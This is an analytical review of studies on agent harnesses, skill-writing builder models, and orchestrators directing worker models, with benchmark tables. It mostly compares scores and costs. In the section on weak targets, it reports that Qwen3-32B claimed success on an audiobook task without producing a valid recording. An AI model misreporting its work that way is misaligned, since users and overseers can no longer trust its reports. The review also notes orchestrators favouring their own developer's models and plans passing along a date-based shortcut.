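
A script that restarts the level after each loss falls between general control logic and knowledge of one game, because it helps in any ARC-AGI-3 game but would make no sense for a terminal task. The model was already instructed in the environment description to restart after losing and to avoid restarting otherwise. Rodionov forbade the model to restart and had the script do it instead. This change added no information about any game, yet it closed between 34% and 60% of the gap to the full ARC-AGI-3 harness. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, it also tripled the cost.

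The harness also determines what the model remembers between moves, which can have a larger effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. Neither setting depends on the game. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the game cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

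For the strongest models, this kind of general support may be nearly enough. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on non-public games with a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a leaderboard score of 99.9 for Astra in a simple harness that preserves its reasoning, though possibly on different games. In their study, Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6 with harnesses it built for itself.

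## Does success depend more on the builder or on the target?

GPT-6 Astra scored over 92 on ARC-AGI-3 in runs where it both built the harness and played the games, so the scores don't separate its skill at building from its skill at playing. Any test that reports one score for one pairing of builder and target has this problem. A large uplift may come from a skilled builder, or from a target that would have improved with almost any sensible harness. If the uplift is small, the harness may be bad, or the target may not have used it.

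A crossed design separates the two abilities by pairing every builder with every target. In this invented example, models A and B each write a harness, and both models then run in both:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed harness | 20 | 60 |
| Harness built by A | 30 | 66 |
| Harness built by B | 34 | 70 |

If each model had built a harness only for itself, both would have gained 10 points and looked equally good at improving themselves. The results from all four pairings show that B is the better builder, since its harness adds 4 more points than A's with either target. A also gains more than B from either harness (10 points against 6 with A's harness, and 14 against 10 with B's).

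In real results, the effects of the builder and the target may not simply add. If B's harness were too complicated for A and raised A's score only to 22, each model would be the better builder for itself, and no single ranking of builders would hold for both targets.

### Builders differ less than targets

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as builders and six of them as targets. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs), MCP-Atlas (500 requests that each need several calls to outside tools) and SkillsBench (86 varied jobs, such as turning an essay into an audiobook). On SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench, builders could write only skills, which are files of instructions that the target opens when it needs them. On MCP-Atlas, they could also edit the system prompt and add to the target's memory.

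The tasks arrived in batches. After each batch, the builder read the records of the target's runs and revised the harness for the next one, so each task was scored before the builder saw it. But the early tasks ran in a barely changed harness, so the averages probably understate what the final harness could do.

Let S(*b*, *t*) be the pass rate of target *t* with builder *b*'s revisions, and S(0, *t*) its pass rate with none. The two abilities are then:

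builder's score(*b*) = average over targets *t* of [S(*b*, *t*) − S(0, *t*)]

target's benefit(*t*) = maximum over builders *b* of [S(*b*, *t*) − S(0, *t*)]

To save runs, Lin and colleagues scored each builder on only three targets and each target with only three builders. The same three models filled both roles: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table gives gains in percentage points, with each target's starting score in brackets.

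| Model | Builder: SWE-bench | Builder: MCP-Atlas | Builder: SkillsBench | Target: SWE-bench | Target: MCP-Atlas | Target: SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 (74.2) | 3.6 (61.0) | 5.8 (25.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 (73.2) | 3.2 (54.0) | 3.5 (24.4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 (66.0) | 3.6 (42.4) | 15.1 (5.8) |
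| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 (26.2) | 7.0 (28.0) | 7.0 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 19.3 (20.7) | 4.3 (25.0) | 1.1 (4.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 (3.6) | 1.0 (3.6) | 5.8 (0.0) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | – | – | – |

The builders performed similarly, with at most 3.1 points between the best and worst on any benchmark. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Opus's revisions added 4.4 points and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B added 3.9. One task suggests that a model may not need to be very capable to write a fix once it has a record of what went wrong. Opus, as the target, had failed a data-processing job because it didn't filter for one type of event. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with the same five steps, and Opus completed the job with either one.

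The similarity between builders is less convincing on MCP-Atlas, where they could edit the most. Opus was the best builder, with an average gain six times that of Qwen3-235B. However, the 3-point gap between the best and worst of the seven builders could be partly luck.

Opus, one of the strongest models, roughly tied with Haiku as the best builder, but as a target it gained much less than the mid-range models did on software repair. Lin and colleagues attribute this to strong models already solving most of the tasks they can. That fits the software repair results, but on SkillsBench Opus gained only 5.8 points even though it failed three-quarters of the tasks. The benefit measure also overstates every target's gain, because it takes the best of three results. Haiku's 2.4-point gain on software repair, for example, came from one builder, and the other two slightly lowered its score. Averaging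 the results from the three builders instead doesn't change which target gained the most on each benchmark.

The choice of target affected the final score far more than the choice of builder did. Opus with its least helpful builder beat Qwen3-235B with its most helpful one by 35, 32 and 19 points on the three benchmarks. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend spending on a better target rather than a better builder, which is good advice for anyone free to choose the target. Someone who has to use Qwen3-235B, perhaps because of cost, would still want a builder, but the choice of builder would matter little. On software repair, all seven builders raised its score from 20.7% to between 35% and 40%.

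*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger crossed test, which paired five builders with six targets on five kinds of task, making 150 combinations. Each builder wrote a skill from the target's own runs, and the skill went straight into the target's prompt. In a quarter of the combinations, the target did worse with the skill than without it. On all five kinds of task, average gains varied more between targets than between builders. On spreadsheet tasks, they ranged from 1.7 to 5.9 points across builders and from 1.5 to 9.7 across targets. GPT-5.4 was the worst builder on these tasks but gained the most as a target, and the best builder was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model. *WikiSkill* (2026) also found that stronger models don't necessarily write better skills.

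Reading the skills is a poor way to choose among them. When GPT-5.4 judged pairs of skills by their text alone, it picked the more useful one 46% of the time. For pairs whose effects differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 16% of the time. The better skills tended to describe a specific failure and how to fix it, while the worse ones gave sensible general advice.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Qian and colleagues, whose builders got widely different results with the same target. But those builders wrote whole programs that could do much of the target's work. A file of advice leaves nearly all the work to the target, so the builder's skill makes less difference.

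### Swapping plans between two models

A builder can also make the main decisions and leave the target to carry them out. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested this on machine monitoring, where the job is to detect faults or predict wear in equipment such as bearings, batteries and wind turbines. For each of 24 public datasets, a model had two hours to write a prediction program using data from some machines. The program then ran on machines or operating conditions that the model had never seen. Its score was:

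*S* = 100 × max(0, 1 − *E*/*B*)

Here *E* is the program's error and *B* is the error of a simple baseline, so a score of 50 means the program's error was half the baseline's. A program that did not run scored zero.

A separate session of GPT-6 Astra then summarized each finished program as a plan of about 500 words. The plans contained no code but recorded every design choice, including settings found by trial and error. Chen and colleagues gave Astra's plans to GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model from the same developer, and Luna's plans to Astra. They told each model to depart from the plan only where it conflicted with the task, and did not reveal the plan's author. They also had both models write plans from a description of each dataset, without seeing any values.

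| Plan | Luna writes the program | Astra writes the program |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's, based on the data | 36.8 | 44.2 (own run, no plan) |
| Luna's, based on the data | 31.0 (own run, no plan) | 31.5 |
| Astra's, without the data | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna's, without the data | 26.0 | 28.0 |

Which model wrote the plan mattered more here than which model wrote the program. Astra's plans scored 12.7 points higher than Luna's when Astra wrote the program, and 5.8 points higher when Luna wrote it. With Luna's plans, the two models scored almost the same. On 16 of the 44 test splits where the comparison was informative, Astra's program made exactly the same predictions as Luna's, although nearly all of its code was different.

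The plans also transferred bad decisions. Luna gained an average of 12.2 points on the 18 datasets where Astra had done better, but lost 13.3 on the six where Astra had done worse. In a dataset of air-handling units, the faults had occurred on the same schedule in every unit, so a program could predict them from the date and time. Plans passed this shortcut from one model to another. When the researchers shifted each unit's clock, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less.

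Astra's advantage came mostly from what it learned by working with the data. Without the data, its plans scored only about 1.5 points higher than Luna's, whichever model carried them out. A builder's success may likewise depend more on getting good feedback on its attempts than on what it knows beforehand.

It is uncertain how far this applies to harnesses, because a plan for one dataset is closer to a solution than to a harness that a target reuses on many tasks, and machine monitoring is a narrow field. Astra's results also fell partly because it was instructed to follow the plan even if it could have found a better one. Both models come from OpenAI. Most conditions were run only once, though repeats of the two main swaps came within a point of the first results.

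### A target too weak to follow its harness

Chen and colleagues also gave the plans to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model small enough to run on a single workstation. Without a plan, it delivered a working program in 57% of runs. With Astra's plans, it delivered one in only 32%, and most of the failed runs ran out of time. With Luna's simpler plans, it delivered one in 53%. Removing neural networks and other complex methods from Astra's plans left the rate about the same, at 31%.

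When Qwen did finish, its programs were about as good with Astra's plans as without them. Chen and colleagues express this as a formula:

expected score = Φ((*θ* − *c*)/*σ*) × *Q*

Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts the margin between the model's capability *θ* and the plan's difficulty *c* into a probability of finishing. *σ* is the amount of random variation, and *Q* is the value of the finished design. Suppose one plan has a *Q* of 40 but is so hard that *θ* = *c*. The model finishes it half the time, for an expected score of 20. The model finishes a simpler plan, with a *Q* of 30 and a margin of one *σ*, 84% of the time, for an expected score of about 25. The simpler plan is therefore better for this target. Chen and colleagues have not measured *θ* or *c*, so the formula is only a way to think about the results.

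Lin and colleagues studied how weak targets fail on SkillsBench. Qwen3-32B opened a skill in only 25% of its runs, and when it did, it followed the skill 14% of the time. The figures for Opus were 96% and 76%. In one run, Qwen identified the right skill but put the request to open it inside a longer message, which the harness rejected. A harness that accepted such requests could easily fix that. In the audiobook task, Qwen opened a skill that listed several ways to generate speech, in case one failed. When the first attempt failed, Qwen never tried the alternatives and eventually reported success without a valid recording.

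Weak targets also drift from their instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after it opened a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored adherence without seeing the models' names, though it was also one of the models it scored.

When the skill is put directly into the prompt, the model no longer has to open it but can still fail to follow it. In the study by Huang, Xu and colleagues, the small Qwen3.5-9B lost an average of 1.7 points on household tasks. On spreadsheets, some skills led it into complicated procedures that it could not carry out reliably.

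### A target held back by its harness

The stronger the target, the more another model's decisions can reduce its performance. A strong target can do worse because it follows a harness faithfully, as Astra did with Luna's plans and GLM-5.2 did with Qwen3.7-Max's harness on general tasks in Evo-Bench.

Success depends on more than strength, because a harness may correct mistakes that a different target doesn't make. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Gemini scored 0.6 to 5.5 points lower in all four domains with a harness evolved with Claude Opus than with its own seed harness. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports larger effects on software-security tasks. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points but raised that of the weaker Gemma-4-31B by 24.5. Gemma gained 32.2 points from a harness built for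 it.

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) traces such differences to the failures each harness was meant to fix. Runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash led to edits that help the target recover from tool errors, whereas runs by GPT-5.4 led to stricter checks on finished files. DeepSeek's harness raised GLM's score by 7.3 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The test set had 55 tasks, so those changes amount to four tasks and two tasks, respectively, and the explanation is more useful than the exact numbers.

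### The range between

A harness helps most when the target model can follow its procedure but does not yet do so unprompted. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes the same pattern and adds that the strongest models still benefit from harnesses on long, complex problems.

Good advice can help such targets even when it comes from other models. In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) extracted skills from runs by Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 and gave them to three other models. The average gains were 7.5 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 10.5 for Qwen3.5-397B and 5.8 for Gemma-4-31B, and all 24 combinations of model, harness and kind of task improved. But experts had helped to sort the skills, and hidden labels on the test tasks determined which skill the target received. Three automatic methods without this help each lowered at least one score. The worst,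 which retrieves the most similar past task, cut Qwen3.5-27B's software-repair score from 45.8% to 9.5% in one harness. Because the skills were pooled, the results also don't show which of the three source models would make the best builder.

A weaker model with a good harness can sometimes outscore a stronger model with a worse one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a harness evolved with Gemini 3 Flash. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems for programmers, Gemini scored 1858 with this harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting harness at the same budget. The evolved harness also raised Fable's score on ALE-Bench, but barely changed its score on the machine-learning tasks of MLE-Bench.

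A model's general ability is only a rough guide to whether it falls in this range. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that smaller Claude, GPT and Gemini models gained more from skills than larger ones in the same family, but Nemotron models barely gained. The range also depends on the task. Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a built harness on software repair but only 1.1 on SkillsBench. On SkillsBench, it opened the skills as often as Opus did but followed them only 35% of the time.

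## Can a strong model direct weaker ones while a task is running?

In run-time orchestration, a strong model (the orchestrator) directs other models (its workers, often called sub-agents). On SkillsBench, Qwen3-235B often opened a skill and then didn't follow it. An orchestrator could respond by repeating the instruction or doing the step itself.

A high score for a team of weaker models led by a strong orchestrator doesn't show that the workers helped, because the orchestrator might have scored as well alone. The workers add something if the team beats the orchestrator working alone in a good harness on a similar budget, or matches it for less money. Few studies make either comparison cleanly.

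### One task, step by step

Suppose the job of counting errors per day now covers five servers, each with its own log format. The orchestrator first splits the job into one piece per server and a final step that adds up the totals. The five pieces don't depend on each other, so five workers can do them at the same time.

The strong model then chooses a worker for each piece of the task. In a set-up published by the software company Quesma, Claude Fable 5 directs three other models. Haiku 4.5 may only read files, Opus 5 edits them and runs commands, and Sonnet 5 reviews the work. Fable's instructions forbid it to edit anything itself.

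The orchestrator then writes the worker's instructions, which need care because a worker usually can't see the orchestrator's conversation. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that writes computer-checkable proofs. For each piece of work, the orchestrator sets the worker's role, instructions, background notes, files and model. The notes might list statements already known to be false, or an earlier worker's findings so that the next one doesn't repeat the search. In the log example, the notes would have to include the exact folder name, the date format and the layout of the results.

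When a worker returns its script, the orchestrator can run the script and check the counts against a few log lines. If something is wrong, the orchestrator can send back the error message, try another worker or do the task itself.

Each of these steps costs money. Say the orchestrator could do one piece itself for 100 cents, a worker charges 20 cents, and writing the instructions and checking the result cost the orchestrator 30 cents. If the worker fails with probability *f* and the orchestrator then takes over, the expected cost in cents is:

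30 + 20 + 100*f*

Delegating costs 70 cents and saves 30 cents when the failure rate is 20%, but it saves nothing when the rate is 50%. A worker with a lower price per token may also cost more per task. Arize's *How cheap models changed multi-agent economics*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, cites a Databricks test in which Sonnet 5 cost $2.09 per coding task and Opus 4.8 cost $1.94, because Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens.

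Errors also accumulate. If workers fail on 20% of pieces and the orchestrator's checks miss a quarter of those failures, 5% of the pieces contain an unnoticed error. All five pieces are then correct only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This assumes the errors are independent, but a mistake in the shared notes, such as the wrong time zone, would spoil all five.

### When delegation backfires

In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared eight models with and without workers on 166 office-style tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation. They judged in advance that delegation would help on 89 of the tasks and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. The workers apparently ran on the same model as the orchestrator, so the study examines when to delegate and doesn't test weaker workers.

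GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't call for it. On all the tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about a quarter less often than it did alone, and its average cost across the benchmark rose by $4.20 per task. Kimi K3 delegated on only 57 tasks. Its success rate across the benchmark rose by 10.2 percentage points, and its average cost fell by $0.40 per task.

Delegation may explain little of such gains. Ding and colleagues found that the version with workers did better or cost less in 625 pairs of runs, and did worse or cost more in 703. But in 305 of the better pairs and 254 of the worse ones, the orchestrator had not delegated anything, so the difference must come from its changed instructions or from chance. Among the pairs where it did delegate, 320 were better and 449 were worse. In over half of the cases where a success turned into a failure, a worker's mistake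 carried through to the final result.

Delegating would still cost more even if the model had good judgment about when to do it. Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a plan for each task that specified when to delegate and what each worker should do. On the tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as when it worked alone. On the delegated tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer steps, by a count meant to reflect parallel work, but cost more than three times as much.

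### Choosing whom to ask

An orchestrator that can call on several models also has to know what each is good at. The benchmark *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much it helps to tell the orchestrator about the other models. Eleven models from seven developers each served as orchestrator on 425 tasks, which were GAIA questions, customer-service requests from τ-bench, and BFCL tasks that require the right sequence of function calls. The orchestrator could do all the work itself or call any of the other ten models, up to ten times per task. The models it called could be stronger or weaker than the orchestrator, and each saw only the text of its subtask.

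The researchers compared five conditions. In the first, the orchestrator knew only the names of its peers. In three others, its prompt also described them, based on public claims, pass rates on practice tasks, or summaries by two other models. In the last, the prompt had no descriptions, but the orchestrator could look up the pass rates.

To judge each delegation, a program labelled the work in progress with one of seven skills, such as finding information or calculating. The delegation counted as good if it went to the peer with the highest pass rate for that skill during practice.

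| Information about peers | Good choices, all tasks | Calls per GAIA question | GAIA score | Cost per GAIA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 0.41 | 40.7% | $0.211 |
| Public claims, in the prompt | 7.5% | 0.28 | 39.5% | $0.194 |
| Pass rates, in the prompt | 20.8% | 0.31 | 40.3% | $0.197 |
| Model-written summaries, in the prompt | 15.5% | 0.29 | 39.3% | $0.205 |
| Pass rates, on request | 29.5% | 0.19 | 40.8% | $0.199 |

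Orchestrators that knew only the names of their ten peers made a good choice in 48 of 339 delegations (14%), little better than the 10% or so expected from random choice. Letting them look up pass rates doubled the share of good choices, to 36 of 122 (30%), but they also delegated less. The improvement came from making fewer bad choices, since the number of good ones also fell. The measure is rough because some pass rates come from very few attempts. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's rate for following a company's policies is based on only 11 attempts.

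None of the descriptions measurably changed the average score. One reason is that the models rarely delegated. On the customer-service tasks, they made only 89 calls in 7,260 runs. Orchestrators that could look up pass rates cost 2% to 8% less than those that knew only the names, but this doesn't show that delegation saves money, because they also delegated less.

Some models' scores changed much more than the average. Gemini-3-Flash gained 16.5 points on GAIA when it could look up pass rates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 4.5 and 6.8 points in all four conditions with descriptions. Each combination ran only once, so these changes may be partly due to chance. Some orchestrators also favoured models from their own developer. GPT-5.5 chose them 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, though over only 52 delegations.

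Gao and colleagues argue that there is much more to gain. They calculated that the average score on GAIA would rise 27 points, to 67.5%, if each orchestrator handed every task to the best peer for the main skill involved. But most of this gain would come from weak models passing their work to strong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored about 93% on GAIA as an orchestrator, so a user would far exceed this supposed ceiling by giving it every question.

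The benchmark also has no condition in which the orchestrator can't delegate. Its results therefore show that information about peers didn't change the average score, but they don't show whether having peers changed it.

### Creating workers as needed

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it never acts on the task itself. Each time it delegates, it creates a new worker by specifying the instructions, relevant background, tools and model. It can delegate up to ten times, and each worker can take up to 50 steps.

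The system seems to do better when the orchestrator selects which background to give workers. On 50 GAIA questions, it scored 96% this way, compared with 86% when workers received only instructions and 84% when they received the orchestrator's whole history. These gaps amount to five and six questions. Clues from earlier steps are missing when workers get only instructions, and hard to find when they get the whole history.

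In the main experiments, Gemini-3-Flash was always the orchestrator and the workers' model varied. The table compares each team's score with the best score each member got working alone in the three or four ordinary harnesses that Ruan and colleagues tried. The Terminal-Bench scores are based on a sample of 70 tasks, and the SWE-bench scores on a sample of 100.

| Set-up | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
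|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 54.6 | 34.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 63.6 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 66.1 | 34.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemini directing Haiku | 60.6 | 35.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini directing DeepSeek | 67.9 | 31.4 | 76.0 |
| Gemini directing Gemini | 80.0 | 52.9 | 82.0 |

Haiku, the smallest of the three models, did slightly better under Gemini's direction than alone on all three benchmarks. But Gemini directing Haiku scored lower than Gemini alone on GAIA, and beat it by only one task on the terminal tasks. The pair's six-point lead over Gemini alone on software repair could also be chance. DeepSeek did worse on software repair under Gemini's direction than alone. The large, consistent gains came when Gemini directed copies of itself, so they don't depend on weaker workers.

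The comparison also did not give each setup the same amount of computation. On GAIA, Gemini directing itself cost $0.79 per question, about eleven times the $0.07 it cost in a minimal loop. Gemini scored 49.1% in that loop with one attempt. Three attempts would cost about $0.21, and at least one of the three was right on 66.1% of the questions. Ruan and colleagues did not test eleven attempts, which would cost about as much as Gemini directing itself. The team with DeepSeek workers was better value, at $0.14 per question, but scored only 1.8 points above Gemini alone in OpenHands.

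Letting the orchestrator pick the worker's model from a mixed pool did not help at first. It scored 72.1% at $0.70 per question, a lower score than with Gemini workers only. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then revised the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, using records of its runs and their costs, which raised the score to 75.2% and cut the cost to $0.57. A builder can therefore improve the choice of workers through the prompt, just as builders could improve the harnesses in earlier tests.

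### Planning before acting

A simpler way to divide the work is to have one model write a plan and another carry it out. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this structure but used the same model for both roles. The model wrote a plan without any tools, then received the plan in a fresh prompt and carried it out. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that this would help most on tasks that involve reading files, where the order of operations matters.

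Starace tested the prediction by measuring the planning harness's gain over ReAct, a standard loop of reasoning and acting. The test subtracted the gain on questions without attached documents from the gain on questions with them. Of ten comparisons, covering five models at two levels of difficulty, one supported the prediction, four contradicted it and five were inconclusive. The supporting result disappeared when Starace excluded runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

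This is weak evidence against planning, since only 16 questions had documents. On the harder ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% with ReAct, so planning could not improve their scores. The ReAct harness also had different web tools, so planning was not the only difference.

Across all questions, the effect of planning varied by model. Gemini with the planning harness answered 86% of the harder questions correctly, which was the best result in the study and had the lowest cost per correct answer. Haiku 4.5 with the same harness answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly, 23 points below its score with its best harness. Haiku might have done better with a plan from a stronger model, as GPT-6 Luna did with Astra's plans for machine monitoring, but Starace deliberately left out such pairings.

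### Does delegation need a strong model?

The company Writer reports a similar divide in a paper about its own harness. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, ran six models on 22 business tasks, some of which required the model to delegate work and merge the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the delegation scores were:

| Model | Delegation score |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 (Writer's own) | 0.86 |
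| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum level of capability to delegate, and that giving a model below that level the option to delegate causes failures. Arize goes further and cites these scores as evidence that cheap workers need an expensive orchestrator.

The scores can't support that. Each model apparently directed copies of itself, so Qwen's low score could reflect poor instructions, poor work or both, and the scores don't show how Qwen workers would do under a strong orchestrator. The 22 tasks also cover nine areas, so probably only two or three tested delegation. Writer's previous harness had no delegation, so there is no score for the same tasks without it. Sonnet might have reached 0.85 by doing all the work itself.

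Average cost per task fell from $0.21 to $0.12 with the paper's new harness, while quality stayed about the same. But the harness also reuses cached input, condenses old messages and limits retries, so the saving can't be credited to delegation. Delegation can still limit cost. A worker reads long documents in its own context and returns a summary of at most 8 kilobytes, which avoids paying for the orchestrator to reread everything the worker saw.

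### Strong orchestrators with cheaper workers

Developers report their best results on web research, which splits naturally into separate searches. In 2025, Anthropic's research system, in which Claude Opus 4 directed Sonnet 4 workers, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in internal tests, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The weaker workers seem to have added a great deal in this case.

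They also added a lot of computation. Ali and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Token count accounted for around 80% of the variation in performance on Anthropic's research test. A single agent might not use that many tokens well, because its context would fill up, so spreading the reading over several contexts is a real advantage. But copies of Opus would have the same advantage, so the result doesn't show that the workers should be weaker.

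More recent models still gain from working in teams, though by less. R&D World (2026) reports scores from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share weights. On BrowseComp, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a team. The older Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. These results are evidence about directing cheaper models only if the workers ran on a cheaper model, and the team and the single agent weren't matched for computation.

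Anthropic has also published a result with cheaper workers. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Arize instead says the 96% is relative to an all-Fable team.

The meaning of the result depends on whether the baseline is a single Fable agent or an all-Fable team. Assuming the system-card scores apply, 96% of the single agent's score is about 84.5%, so the mixed team would do somewhat worse than Fable alone for less than half the price. With the all-Fable team as the baseline, the mixed team would score about 89.6%, slightly better than Fable alone, but the 46% would then also be relative to the all-Fable team's cost. If a team still used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and cost rose in proportion, the mixed team would cost about 1.7 times as much as Fable alone.

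### A small model in charge

The orchestrator can be weaker than the models it directs. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to direct larger ones, including GPT-5. Unlike most of the orchestrators above, this model was trained for the role, with rewards for correct answers, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools.

The table compares it with the untrained model it started from, Qwen3-8B, and with GPT-5. The tests are Humanity's Last Exam (HLE); FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several sources; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. "Basic tools" means search, code and similar functions, but no other models. Costs are averages over the first two tests.

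| Set-up | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B directing other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| Trained 8B model directing others | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |
| GPT-5, basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |

The workers clearly contributed, because Qwen3-8B could answer very few of the exam questions alone. Most of the gain came from access to stronger models, and the untrained Qwen relied heavily on GPT-5. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. The trained model slightly outscored GPT-5 at less than a third of the price, not counting the cost of training. It also outscored the other orchestrators when Su and colleagues replaced its workers with models it had not trained with.

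A strong model can do worse with weaker models to direct than without them if it delegates work it should do itself. GPT-5 scored 14 to 17 points lower when it could direct other models than when it had only basic tools. Su and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 passing most of the work to GPT-5-mini.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a small orchestrator, Qwen3-8B, which scored 57.0% on GAIA when directing Gemini-3-Flash workers. Training Qwen on 2,000 records of Gemini orchestrating raised the score to 68.5%, but the cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. The improved score was only about two points above Gemini alone in OpenHands, and well below the 80.0% that Gemini reached when it directed copies of itself.

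A weaker model can also do the work itself and ask for help only when it needs it. In what Anthropic calls the advisor pattern, Sonnet 5 carries out the task and consults Fable 5 about once. According to The Decoder, the pair reached about 92% of Fable's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, at 63% of the cost. Sonnet's solo score would be needed to tell how much of that performance is due to Fable's advice.

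## Can a model orchestrate or improve itself?

Some of the largest gains from run-time orchestration came when Gemini-3-Flash directed copies of itself. People use "self-orchestration" for this and for other arrangements, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. A model can be both manager and workers inside a loop that a person wrote. It can write the program that controls when it runs next and what input it gets. It can follow a long procedure from its own prompt, without an outside program to track which step it is on. It can also revise its own harness between batches of tasks.

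### One model as manager and workers

*GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench, either in a single call or as a team of copies of the same model. Every call in the team started with an empty context, and the copies communicated only through shared files that held a plan, notes and the current solution.

The manager first writes a short strategy and a few tasks. One worker then lists possible approaches and pitfalls without writing any code. After that, the manager picks one task at a time, and a fresh worker carries it out and rewrites the solution and the notes. For 73 of the 100 problems, the harness can run the public example tests on each new solution. A failed test keeps the loop going even if the manager tries to end it. The harness allows at most ten rounds.

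These are coding problems, not agentic tasks. Each answer is a single program, the model has no tools, and only the test results change in response to its actions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Passes over the problems | Single call | Manager and workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 66.8 | 92.4 | +25.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 70.4 | 81.2 | +10.8 |
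| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 5 | 84.2 | 93.0 | +8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 80.8 | 88.0 | +7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 88.4 | 92.0 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 26 | 44 | +18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 88 | 95 | +7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 62 | 69 | +7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 90.4 | – | – |

The one-pass results are less reliable because they come from an earlier version of the loop, which had four rounds and no example tests, and because a gateway sent the requests to various providers. Fable 5 ran only with single calls because of its price.

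An eleventh model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave usable answers only with reasoning switched off. Gao and colleagues tested four models that way, with two limits on the length of each reply:

| Model, reasoning off | 16,000 tokens, five passes | 128,000 tokens, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.4 → 65.0 | 33 → 76 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 22.2 → 33.2 | 26 → 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.0 → 22.6 | 18 → 21 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.2 → 27.4 | 35 → 27 |

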